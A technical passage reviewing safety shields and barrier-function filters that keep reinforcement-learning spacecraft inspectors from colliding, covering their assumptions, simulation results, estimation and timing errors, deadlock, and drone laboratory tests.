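| 0 m | At the chief | At the chief | Met, because the loop is closed |
| 1 m | At the chief | 38 m behind | Not met, because the front of the loop has yet to slide past the chief |
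| 10 m | 200 m ahead | 177 m behind | Met |
| 10 m | 300 m ahead | 77 m behind | Not met |

In the third row, the loop drifts past the chief during the four orbits, so the check has to use the time points to confirm that the deputy misses the chief. For elliptical orbits, Stephenson and Schaub derive similar bounds from the differences between the two spacecraft's orbital elements.

The condition is stricter than necessary because it counts only distance along the line of flight. As Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge, a deputy's vertical and sideways motion can be enough to prevent a collision. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) includes a maneuver in which the spacecraft first sets up vertical and sideways separation from its target and then drifts past it from behind. The shield would reject such a pass if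 it took much more than four orbits.

Even so, the shield checks much farther ahead than the drift rule that Dunlap and colleagues use, which covers 500 seconds, no longer than one of the shield's initial gaps between time points. A deputy at rest 100 meters to the side of the orbital plane satisfies that rule but later drifts into the 10-meter zone around the chief. The shield would reject that path, but a tiny correction can be enough to fix it. Under the circular model, adding 5 millimeters per second away from the Earth puts the deputy on a closed path that misses the chief by almost 11 meters.

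A path that is safe forever can still end a deputy's mission, because one of the two acceptable outcomes is that the deputy drifts away and never returns. Stephenson and Schaub end a training flight when a deputy is more than 1 kilometer from the chief, but their shield doesn't enforce this limit.

### When canceling a burn is not enough

The guarantee fails if two deputies burn at the same time. Suppose deputies A and B both choose burns toward the same empty viewpoint. Each burn may be safe against the other deputy's old path, but the two could collide there. Stephenson and Schaub assume that only one deputy needs a new action at any moment, but every deputy needs one at the start of a flight. They don't explain how the shield handles this.

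Two deputies' decisions can also coincide later. AVS Lab's *RSO Inspection*, a public code example with one deputy, advances in 5-second steps. If two deputies each burned every ten minutes at unrelated times in a simulation with the same step length, about one decision in 120 would fall in the same step as the other deputy's. The software could avoid the problem by processing the two decisions in order and giving the second deputy's shield the first deputy's new path.

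Each shield also needs the current position and velocity of every other spacecraft. Stephenson and Schaub assume that deputies this close together can communicate freely. If B changes its velocity by 0.1 meters per second and A's shield still uses B's old path, the predicted position is wrong by about 10 meters after 100 seconds. Each deputy therefore has to announce its burn before another deputy makes one. The deputies could pass around a digital token, with only the deputy holding it allowed to burn.

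The argument also assumes that every deputy starts on a safe path. In the tests, each deputy starts 250 to 750 meters from the chief in a random direction, with a random relative velocity of up to 1 meter per second. This procedure doesn't ensure that the starting paths are passively safe. If one isn't, canceling the first burn would leave the deputy in danger, and the shield would have to find a different burn. It usually has plenty of choices at these distances, but the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

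Finally, the deputies must move as the shield predicts. The simulator includes air drag and the effect of the Earth's flattened shape (J2), but the shield's model leaves both out. While the deputies are working, each new check limits the resulting error by starting from their actual positions. But a path that just missed the keep-out zone at the last check may now cut slightly into it, and then canceling the next burn no longer meets the condition.

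A safety margin can absorb small errors of this kind. The single-deputy study enforced a distance of 20 meters to guarantee 10, although its fixed time step could use up the entire 10-meter margin. The later study enforced 10 meters. The public code example gives each spacecraft a collision radius of only 2 meters. If the tests used the same setting, a deputy could have entered the keep-out zone without the simulator recording a collision.

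A failed deputy gets no new checks, so its errors keep growing. Imperfect burns may matter more than drag or J2. For its smaller burns, the CAPSTONE 02 study assumes a typical error of 2.8 millimeters per second along the direction of thrust, plus an error that grows with the size of the burn. In low Earth orbit, an along-track velocity error of 2.8 millimeters per second would move a deputy about 50 meters in one orbit, five times the radius of the keep-out zone. The lunar method includes such errors in its safety check, but the shield assumes the deputy makes each burn exactly as planned.

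### What the shield costs

Stephenson and Schaub tested the shield in three settings, with 1,000 simulated flights each, and flew the same networks without it for comparison. The chief was in a different orbit each time, between 500 and 1,100 kilometers above the Earth. A flight succeeded if, within ten orbits, the deputies inspected 90 percent of the points that were ever lit, without colliding or exceeding the fuel limit. In the table, delta-v is the total for all deputies.

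| Deputies and training | Shield | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Mean time | Mean delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Off | 98.7% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.18 orbits | 2.63 m/s |
| One | On | 99.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.42 orbits | 2.93 m/s |
| Two, copies of a network trained alone | Off | 84.9% | 15.0% | 0% | 1.74 orbits | 4.70 m/s |
| Two, copies of a network trained alone | On | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.83 orbits | 5.19 m/s |
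| Two, trained together | Off | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0% | 2.37 orbits | 3.61 m/s |
| Two, trained together | On | 93.3% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.97 orbits | 4.18 m/s |

No shielded flight ended in a collision. With 1,000 flights per setting, this gives about 95 percent confidence that the true collision rate in each setting is below 0.3 percent.

The table uses the numbers in the paper's figures, which disagree with its text on some of the single-deputy results. The text gives a collision rate of 1 percent but later says the shield prevented three collisions, which would be 0.3 percent. It also gives a failure rate of 2 percent with the shield on, compared with 0.3 percent in the figure. It is therefore unclear whether the shield raised the overall success rate with one deputy or slightly lowered it.

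The shield changed about 36 percent of the single deputy's burns, by an average of 0.052 meters per second. Only about 1 percent of unshielded flights ended in a collision, so most of these changes probably didn't prevent an imminent crash. A network can safely fly toward the chief if it always makes another burn in time, but the shield rejects any path that depends on that next burn.

The penalty isn't always this large. In the single-deputy study, the shield changed only 5.6 percent of burns and eliminated the collisions that had ended 0.2 percent of flights. Average fuel use fell from 2.8 to 2.6 meters per second, and average time fell from 3.2 to 2.9 orbits. Those flights were easier in some ways because the chief's orbit was circular and the deputy started with almost no relative velocity. Stephenson and colleagues were surprised that the shield improved performance and did not explain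 why.

They also compared their fuel use with that in an inspection study that used continuous thrust, where a deputy needed 12.86 to 26 meters per second. Their deputies needed 10 to 20 percent as much but took 2.9 orbits instead of about 0.6. The inspection tasks differed, so short burns may not account for the whole difference.

Operators can also enlarge the keep-out zone without retraining the network. In one example flight, Stephenson and Schaub increased the zone's radius from 10 to 100 meters. The deputy stayed outside it and still finished the inspection, though less efficiently.

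### Why copied networks collide

The two copies of the network trained alone shared a record of which parts of the chief they had inspected, but neither received the other deputy's position. Both deputies tended to fly to the same well-lit region. The network's actions were partly random but varied so little that the deputies often followed nearly the same path. They collided in 15 percent of unshielded flights.

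Dunlap and colleagues also flew copies of a network trained alone, but always with the filter on, so their results don't include a comparable collision rate.

Flying close together also wastes the second deputy, because both take similar pictures at any given time. Stephenson and Schaub think the copied pair still finished sooner than one deputy because their slightly different paths widened their combined view. A single deputy often just misses a few points at the edge and has to come back for them.

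To encourage the deputies to spread out, Stephenson and Schaub trained two together and gave each the other's position and velocity. The resulting network works only for a team of two. In the example flight, the deputies took clearly different paths, and often one inspected the chief while the other made a wider loop out of range. The deputies trained together used less fuel than the copied pair, and without the shield they collided about a quarter as often.

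The shield lowered this pair's success rate the most, by 3 percentage points. It eliminated the collisions, but 6.8 percent of flights now ran out of time. Stephenson and Schaub don't explain the timeouts. One possible reason is that a deputy on a wide loop has to wait longer for another chance to inspect if the shield changes or cancels its burn. Running out of time is still much less serious than a collision, which could destroy the satellite.

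### Whether the second deputy is worth it

With the shield on, two copied deputies finished 24 percent sooner than one but used 77 percent more fuel. The pair trained together took 23 percent longer than one deputy and used 43 percent more fuel. A single deputy can also finish sooner if its training penalizes fuel less. The unshielded copied pair did only slightly better than single deputies trained with different fuel penalties. Stephenson and Schaub conclude that a second deputy brings little benefit when the chief is a simple sphere.

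They suggest that this is mostly because a second deputy uses extra fuel to avoid collisions. For the copied pair, their results suggest another cause. Without the shield, neither deputy tried to avoid the other, yet the pair already used 2.07 meters per second more than one deputy. Switching on the shield added only 0.49. The second deputy probably used much of the extra fuel to get into position, since each deputy starts up to 750 meters away and may be moving in the wrong direction.

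Stephenson and Schaub expect joint training to become necessary for more complex targets, such as a space station, though they did not test any. Two deputies flying almost the same path can still see every lit point on a spherical chief as the sunlight moves around it. But one module of a station can block the view of another, so the deputies may have to look from different sides to see everything.

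## What the safety guarantee assumes

A safety filter comes with a proof that no deputy will break a limit, but the proof holds only under certain conditions. For a filter that corrects thrust continuously, the argument has six premises:

1. Every deputy starts inside the safe set.
2. The filter has the exact position and velocity of every deputy.
3. Every deputy obeys its filter.
4. The filter updates its commands continuously.
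5. The spacecraft move exactly as the filter's equations predict.
6. At every moment, some available command meets all the barrier conditions.

If all six premises are true, every barrier function stays at or above zero and no deputy breaks a limit. The failures in the 2023 test happened because there was no usable command. Separate filters on five deputies could not satisfy the pairwise Sun rule together with their other limits. The other premises can fail even when no limits conflict.

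### Starting inside the safe set

It is easy to start a simulation in a safe state. In the learned-deputy study, Dunlap and colleagues start the deputies at rest and draw new positions if two would collide. On a real mission, a deputy may already be in an unsafe state when a filter has to take over from another controller or restart after a fault.

The barrier condition partly covers this case. When $h$ is negative, the right side of $\dot{h} \geq -\gamma h$ is positive, so $h$ has to rise. With $\gamma$ at 0.05 per second, a violation must shrink by at least 63 percent every 20 seconds.

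However, the thrusters may be too weak for that. Suppose the filter takes over a deputy that is 11 meters from the chief's center and closing at 1 meter per second. The 2023 braking formula then requires an outward acceleration of about 0.23 meters per second squared, but the deputy can produce at most 0.144. The filter in the learned-deputy study has no slack in its collision conditions, so a filter like it would find no valid command, even though braking would still slow the deputy. The designer needs a separate rule for this case, such as braking as hard as possible.

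### Estimated positions

In the learned-deputy study, each network receives only a rough description of its neighbors, while the filter receives their exact positions and velocities. On a real spacecraft, the network and the filter would both have to work from estimates.

Designers can respond by widening each limit according to how uncertain the estimates are. *Safe Multi-Agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions* (Parikh, van Wijk and Majji, 2025) simulates this with two small servicing modules under conventional control. The modules start on the surface of a tumbling satellite and have 300 seconds to move to new places on it, where their thrusters can slow its rotation more effectively. Each module measures its distance to several radio units on a nearby mothership. A Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, combines these distances with gyroscope readings to produce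 an estimated position and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate.

The safety filter treats each module as a sphere and enlarges its radius by

$$\eta = \xi\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_z^2},$$

where the designer chooses the constant $\xi$. Two modules of radius $r$ must then keep their centers at least $2r + \eta_1 + \eta_2$ apart, so they can fly closer together when their estimates are good.

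Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that a filter loses its formal guarantee when it uses estimates. The margin does not restore the guarantee, because the true error can exceed any fixed multiple of its standard deviation. The margin also covers only position errors, although the barrier condition depends on velocity too.

In 488 of 500 simulated runs (97.6 percent), the modules broke no limit. The other 12 runs included violations of the limits on distance between modules and distance from the satellite. If the modules are standard 10-centimeter cubes, the worst violation put their centers about 11 centimeters apart instead of the required 17. A violation does not always mean contact, because the limit treats each module as a sphere larger than the module itself, but two cubes that close could touch at their edges or corners.

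These figures describe a combined system. A central barrier filter took control only when the modules were about to hit each other. The rest of the time, a planning method with soft limits kept them away from the satellite. Parikh and colleagues do not report matching runs without the added margin, so it is unclear how much the margin helped.

Velocity errors may matter more than position errors for inspecting deputies. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes typical navigation errors of 0.5 meters and 5 millimeters per second. A velocity error of that size hardly changes a stopping distance, but it shifts the predicted path by about 2.4 meters over the 500 seconds of the drift rule. A margin of three standard deviations for velocity error alone would add about 7 meters to the 10-meter limit.

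### Late and lost messages

Separate filters also depend on messages from the other deputies. Neither Parikh and colleagues nor Dunlap and colleagues tested late or lost messages, but the thrust limits indicate roughly how much a delay would matter.

Suppose two deputies were closing at 1 meter per second when one last received a message from the other. Since then, the other may have been thrusting toward it at full power along one axis. A conservative filter must allow for this by using a shorter distance and a higher closing speed than at the time of the message. The last column of the table shows how much separation beyond the 10-meter limit the deputies need for both to stop in time.

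| Age of last message | Possible error in position | Possible error in velocity | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | 3.2 m |
| 1 s | 0.04 m | 0.08 m/s | 3.8 m |
| 5 s | 1.0 m | 0.42 m/s | 7.5 m |
| 10 s | 4.2 m | 0.83 m/s | 14.9 m |
| 30 s | 37.5 m | 2.5 m/s | 77 m |

A deputy can therefore miss a few messages without much trouble. After a longer silence, its filter needs a tighter bound on where the other deputy could be, which the speed rule provides as long as the other deputy's filter still works. Under the 2023 rules, a deputy 100 meters from the chief can fly no faster than 0.41 meters per second, so each second of silence adds only about 0.4 meters to the uncertainty in its position.

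### A deputy that does not cooperate

A neighboring spacecraft might lose thrust, run faulty software or have no filter. If it only drifts, the stricter collision limit for an obstacle that cannot brake is enough.

Although the stopping distance doubles, using this stricter limit for every pair lowers the highest permitted closing speed at any given distance by only about 29 percent. With the 2023 values, two deputies 20 meters apart could still close at 1.25 meters per second. The speed rule already limits them to 0.81 meters per second when they are 100 meters from the chief.

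The stricter limit also makes it easier to divide the braking between separate filters. At this limit, the pair needs a combined acceleration of only 0.078 meters per second squared, which either deputy can provide alone. Each filter can therefore make its own deputy supply all the required braking whenever the pair has to brake, and use only half of the allowance when the pair does not. Two deputies that follow this rule stay apart even if one of them starts to drift. A deputy between two others may still have conflicting braking requirements.

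A deputy that keeps thrusting toward its neighbor is much harder to guard against than one that drifts. Both have equally strong thrusters, so the neighbor cannot reduce the closing speed by braking until the fault ends. If two deputies are closing at 1 meter per second and one has a thruster stuck on for 30 seconds, the working deputy needs about 41 meters to stop, compared with 6.4 if the faulty one drifts. The working deputy could often escape sooner by moving sideways, but the braking formula does not include that maneuver.

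Lederer and colleagues' two-stage filter tolerates uncooperative agents only while some agent finds and carries out a command that is safe whatever the others do. Otherwise, the filter relies on a fallback that works only if every agent uses it, so one uncooperative agent invalidates the proof.

### Safe but stuck

The guarantee covers safety but not progress. Two deputies that both avoid a collision can end up blocking each other, a situation called deadlock.

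Parikh and colleagues found an example with a different avoidance method, which predicts a module's path and checks it for collisions. The method measures clearance by how much it must enlarge the shapes of two objects before they touch. When it predicts a collision, it looks for a new path with more clearance.

In one simulation, two modules were due to cross the same point at the same time. Their paths were symmetrical, so both made matching corrections and briefly got stuck. Parikh and colleagues expect position errors to break this deadlock in practice, because two real modules would never have perfectly matching information. In a head-on approach, one module spent a long time following the other's path, away from its own destination.

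In the crossing example, the barrier filter let both modules pass with a total impulse of 2.03 newton-seconds. The collision-checking method needed 3.27 newton-seconds, 61 percent more. Parikh and colleagues also tried delaying one module's start, which avoided the collision without any corrective maneuver. However, this approach requires planning before the flight and scales poorly to larger teams.

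Barrier filters can cause deadlock too. If two deputies approach exactly head-on, the filter's smallest correction acts only along the line between them, so it makes them brake but does not steer them around each other. The Coriolis effect and small errors would usually break the symmetry, but the deputies might waste fuel while they block each other.

### A filter that acts once a second

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a computer updates the command at intervals and holds it constant in between. Dunlap and colleagues run the learned-deputy filter once a second because they note that running the filter only as often as the network, every 10 seconds, can cause violations.

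A thrust that is safe at first can become unsafe if the deputy holds it too long between filter updates. For a deputy 3 meters from a limit and closing at 0.1 meters per second, the simple stopping-distance barrier with $\gamma$ at 0.05 per second permits a forward thrust of 0.47 newtons. If the deputy holds this thrust for 10 seconds, it will be 4 centimeters from the limit and closing at 0.49 meters per second, and it will need 1.45 meters to stop. With updates every second, the filter would have reduced the thrust long before that.

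Discrete-time barriers address this by checking the predicted state at the next update instead of the present rate of change:

$$h(\mathbf{x}_{k+1}) \geq (1-\gamma_d)\,h(\mathbf{x}_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma_d \leq 1.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the state at update $k$, and $\gamma_d$ is the largest fraction of $h$ that the deputy may use up in one step. In the example, $\gamma_d = 0.39$ matches the earlier setting over 10 seconds. The filter then permits only 0.03 newtons of forward thrust, because it accounts for where that thrust will leave the deputy.

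Hobbs and colleagues report that discrete-time barriers are an option when a filter has to run at a low rate. These barriers need a slower solver and check safety only at each update. If such a barrier depends only on position, a deputy moving at 3.46 meters per second relative to another could enter a 10-meter zone by about 15 centimeters between two checks a second apart. The continuous-time filter is faster, so it can run more often instead, and the processor tests suggest that spacecraft computers can usually run it fast enough.

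Marchesini, Roque and Dimarogonas, in *Corridor MPC for Multi-Agent Inspection of Orbiting Structures*, offer a third solution. They keep the continuous-time condition but add a margin for what can happen before the next update. In its simplest form, the condition becomes

$$\nabla h \cdot (f + gu) + \alpha(h) \geq L\,\Delta t + c\,\varepsilon_d.$$

$\Delta t$ is the interval between updates, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the left side can fall. The last term allows for outside disturbances of up to $\varepsilon_d$, where $c$ measures how strongly they affect $h$.

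The published simulation placed three inspectors around the International Space Station, with conventional controllers that updated every 0.1 seconds. Each inspector had its own orbit and had to stay within 7 meters of its planned position, so it did not need to avoid the others actively. All three stayed within their limits, but the simulation covers only 3 minutes of a 93-minute orbit and leaves out sensor noise. The planned positions also come within 14 meters of each other, so two inspectors could collide while staying within their limits if each was at the edge of its permitted region on the side facing the other.

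With the settings that Marchesini and colleagues used, an inspector exactly on its planned path has a reserve of 0.049, in the units of the position condition. The timing margin uses 0.005 of this reserve with updates every 0.1 seconds, but would need about 0.055 with updates every second. No command could then satisfy the condition, even on the planned path, unless the designer widened the permitted region or changed other settings. The learned-deputy filter updates once a second without a timing margin, so its proof does not cover the time between updates.

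### Errors in the model

The filters that Dunlap and colleagues use ignore drag and the Earth's uneven gravity. Marchesini and colleagues assume that these effects accelerate their inspectors by at most 2 to 3 millionths of a meter per second squared, tens of thousands of times less than the acceleration from a deputy's thrusters. The effects hardly matter over a few seconds of braking, but they could move a deputy by about 0.4 meters over the 500 seconds of the drift rule.

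An orbit that is not quite circular causes larger errors. Suppose the chief's orbit has an eccentricity of 0.01, so its distance from the Earth's center varies by 1 percent either side of the average. At 100 meters above the chief, the error in the modeled acceleration can reach about 10 millionths of a meter per second squared, enough to move a drifting deputy by 1.3 meters in 500 seconds. A deputy that parks at that height when the chief is closest to the Earth will drift about 57 meters along the orbit on each trip around the Earth, because the circular formula gives a velocity that is wrong by about 3 millimeters per second.

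Weak thrusters affect braking more directly. The braking figure of 0.078 meters per second squared leaves about 6 percent of full thrust to counter natural motion. Close to the chief, most of that reserve can make up for a thruster that underperforms. If thrust falls 10 percent short, a deputy that starts braking from 1 meter per second at the last permitted moment will cross the limit by about a quarter of a meter.

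Robust barriers are designed for such errors, up to the worst disturbance within a stated range. The last term in Marchesini and colleagues' condition serves this purpose. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related method from the STARS program that checks whether a backup maneuver would still work under any disturbance within the range. These methods protect a deputy only if the stated range is correct, and a wide range makes the deputy more cautious all the time.

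Risk-sensitive barriers let the designer choose something between the average case and the worst case. Lederer and colleagues measure the risk of an uncertain loss $C$ as

$$R_\beta[C] = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta C}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over possible outcomes. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the result is the ordinary average. As $\beta$ increases, bad outcomes count for more. In simulations with two, three and four simple agents, a higher $\beta$ led to fewer violations. With two or three agents, the extra caution barely affected how well they followed their targets, but with four their tracking error grew.

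The method also gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. After the first step, the bound is $e^{-\beta\varepsilon}$ per step, where $\varepsilon$ is an extra margin in the barrier condition. To keep the total below about 1 percent over 1,000 steps, $\beta\varepsilon$ would have to be about 11.5. Lederer and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to zero in their experiments, which makes the per-step bound 100 percent, so only the simulations support the claim that these particular filters were safe.

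### Tests with drones

Parts of the system have flown on quadrotors in the Local Intelligent Network of Collaborative Satellites (LINCS) Laboratory, which the STARS program developed. A computer simulates the orbital motion, and the quadrotors follow a scaled-down version of it inside a cage while cameras track their positions.

In their laboratory study, Dunlap and colleagues used one drone in each experiment to represent a single deputy. They ran six experiments with simulated positions and repeated three of them with the drone's measured positions. In the collision test, 1.5 centimeters in the cage represented 1 meter in space, so small errors in the drone's measured position became large errors in the position the filter used.

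In that test, the drone sometimes crossed the 10-meter limit even when the filter kept the simulated deputy outside it, because the drone did not follow the simulated path exactly and the filter received no information about the difference. When the filter used measured positions, the simulated deputy also crossed the limit but then stayed close to it. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this recovery to the barrier condition, which pushes a deputy back after a violation. But a designer cannot rely on the braking formula alone for this, because it uses the square root of the distance to the limit, and that distance is negative once the deputy has crossed, so it has no real square root.

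A network trained on exact positions was also affected by measurement noise. It kept adjusting thrust in response, and the drone gradually left its expected path. When the drone got too close to a wall, the laboratory's own safety filter had to turn it away. This second filter, designed for quadrotors, also keeps them from hitting each other. Researchers testing several drones would therefore have to check which of the two filters prevented a collision.

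None of these experiments tested avoidance between deputies, and Dunlap and colleagues leave tests with several deputies to future work. Hobbs and colleagues later published a photograph of two drones flying together in the laboratory. They report that the team combined the filter with its controllers for several deputies in that laboratory, but they give no results for avoidance between the drones. In Lei and colleagues' drone test, the filter never had to enforce the minimum separation.

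The Air Force and Colorado studies report no tests in orbit. Adams and colleagues mention an experiment on NASA's Starling mission as an example of autonomy across several spacecraft, but that experiment concerned changing and maintaining orbits, not close inspection. The 2026 inspection studies by Quinn and colleagues and by Pilone and Bucchioni took place in simulation.

### Accepting a small probability of violation

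Since navigation and thrust are never exact, a designer can also decide how often a safety violation is acceptable. The 2026 chance-constrained study does this for one simulated inspector around a Galileo navigation satellite. A neural network chooses each next viewpoint from a set of 100, all 50 meters from the satellite's center, and the inspector flies there with a single burn. The inspector must stay outside a zone 30 meters in radius.

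Whether a path enters the zone depends partly on chance. In one example, the planned path came within 29.8 meters of the center, just inside the zone. With random errors added, the inspector entered the zone in 62 percent of cases.

During training, the reward for each transfer is $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is mainly for new coverage and $c$ is 1 if the inspector enters the zone and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm raises the penalty $\lambda$ when entries are more frequent than the designer allows and lowers it when they are rarer. The network learns to avoid risky transfers without calculating their risk during flight.

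The study compares this network with a conventional planner that adds a fixed 5-meter margin to the zone. The designer allowed the network to enter the zone on 2 percent of transfers.

| | Learned planner | Fixed 5-meter margin |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers that entered the zone | 0.47% | 1.14% |
| Share of the visible surface inspected | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Transfers per inspection | 24.7 | 19.2 |
| Delta-v | 11.5 m/s | 9.2 m/s |

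The learned planner was safer per transfer but used 25 percent more fuel. The limit applies to the average transfer, not to a whole inspection. If violations are independent, the learned planner has about an 11 percent chance of entering the zone at least once per inspection, compared with about 20 percent for the fixed margin. At the full 2 percent allowed per transfer, the chance would be about 39 percent. A spacecraft can enter the zone without hitting the satellite, which is only 13 meters across.

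With several deputies, the designer would also have to set an acceptable risk for each pair, which the study does not cover. A planner of this kind could work above a filter rather than replace it, as Pilone and Bucchioni's waypoint planner did.
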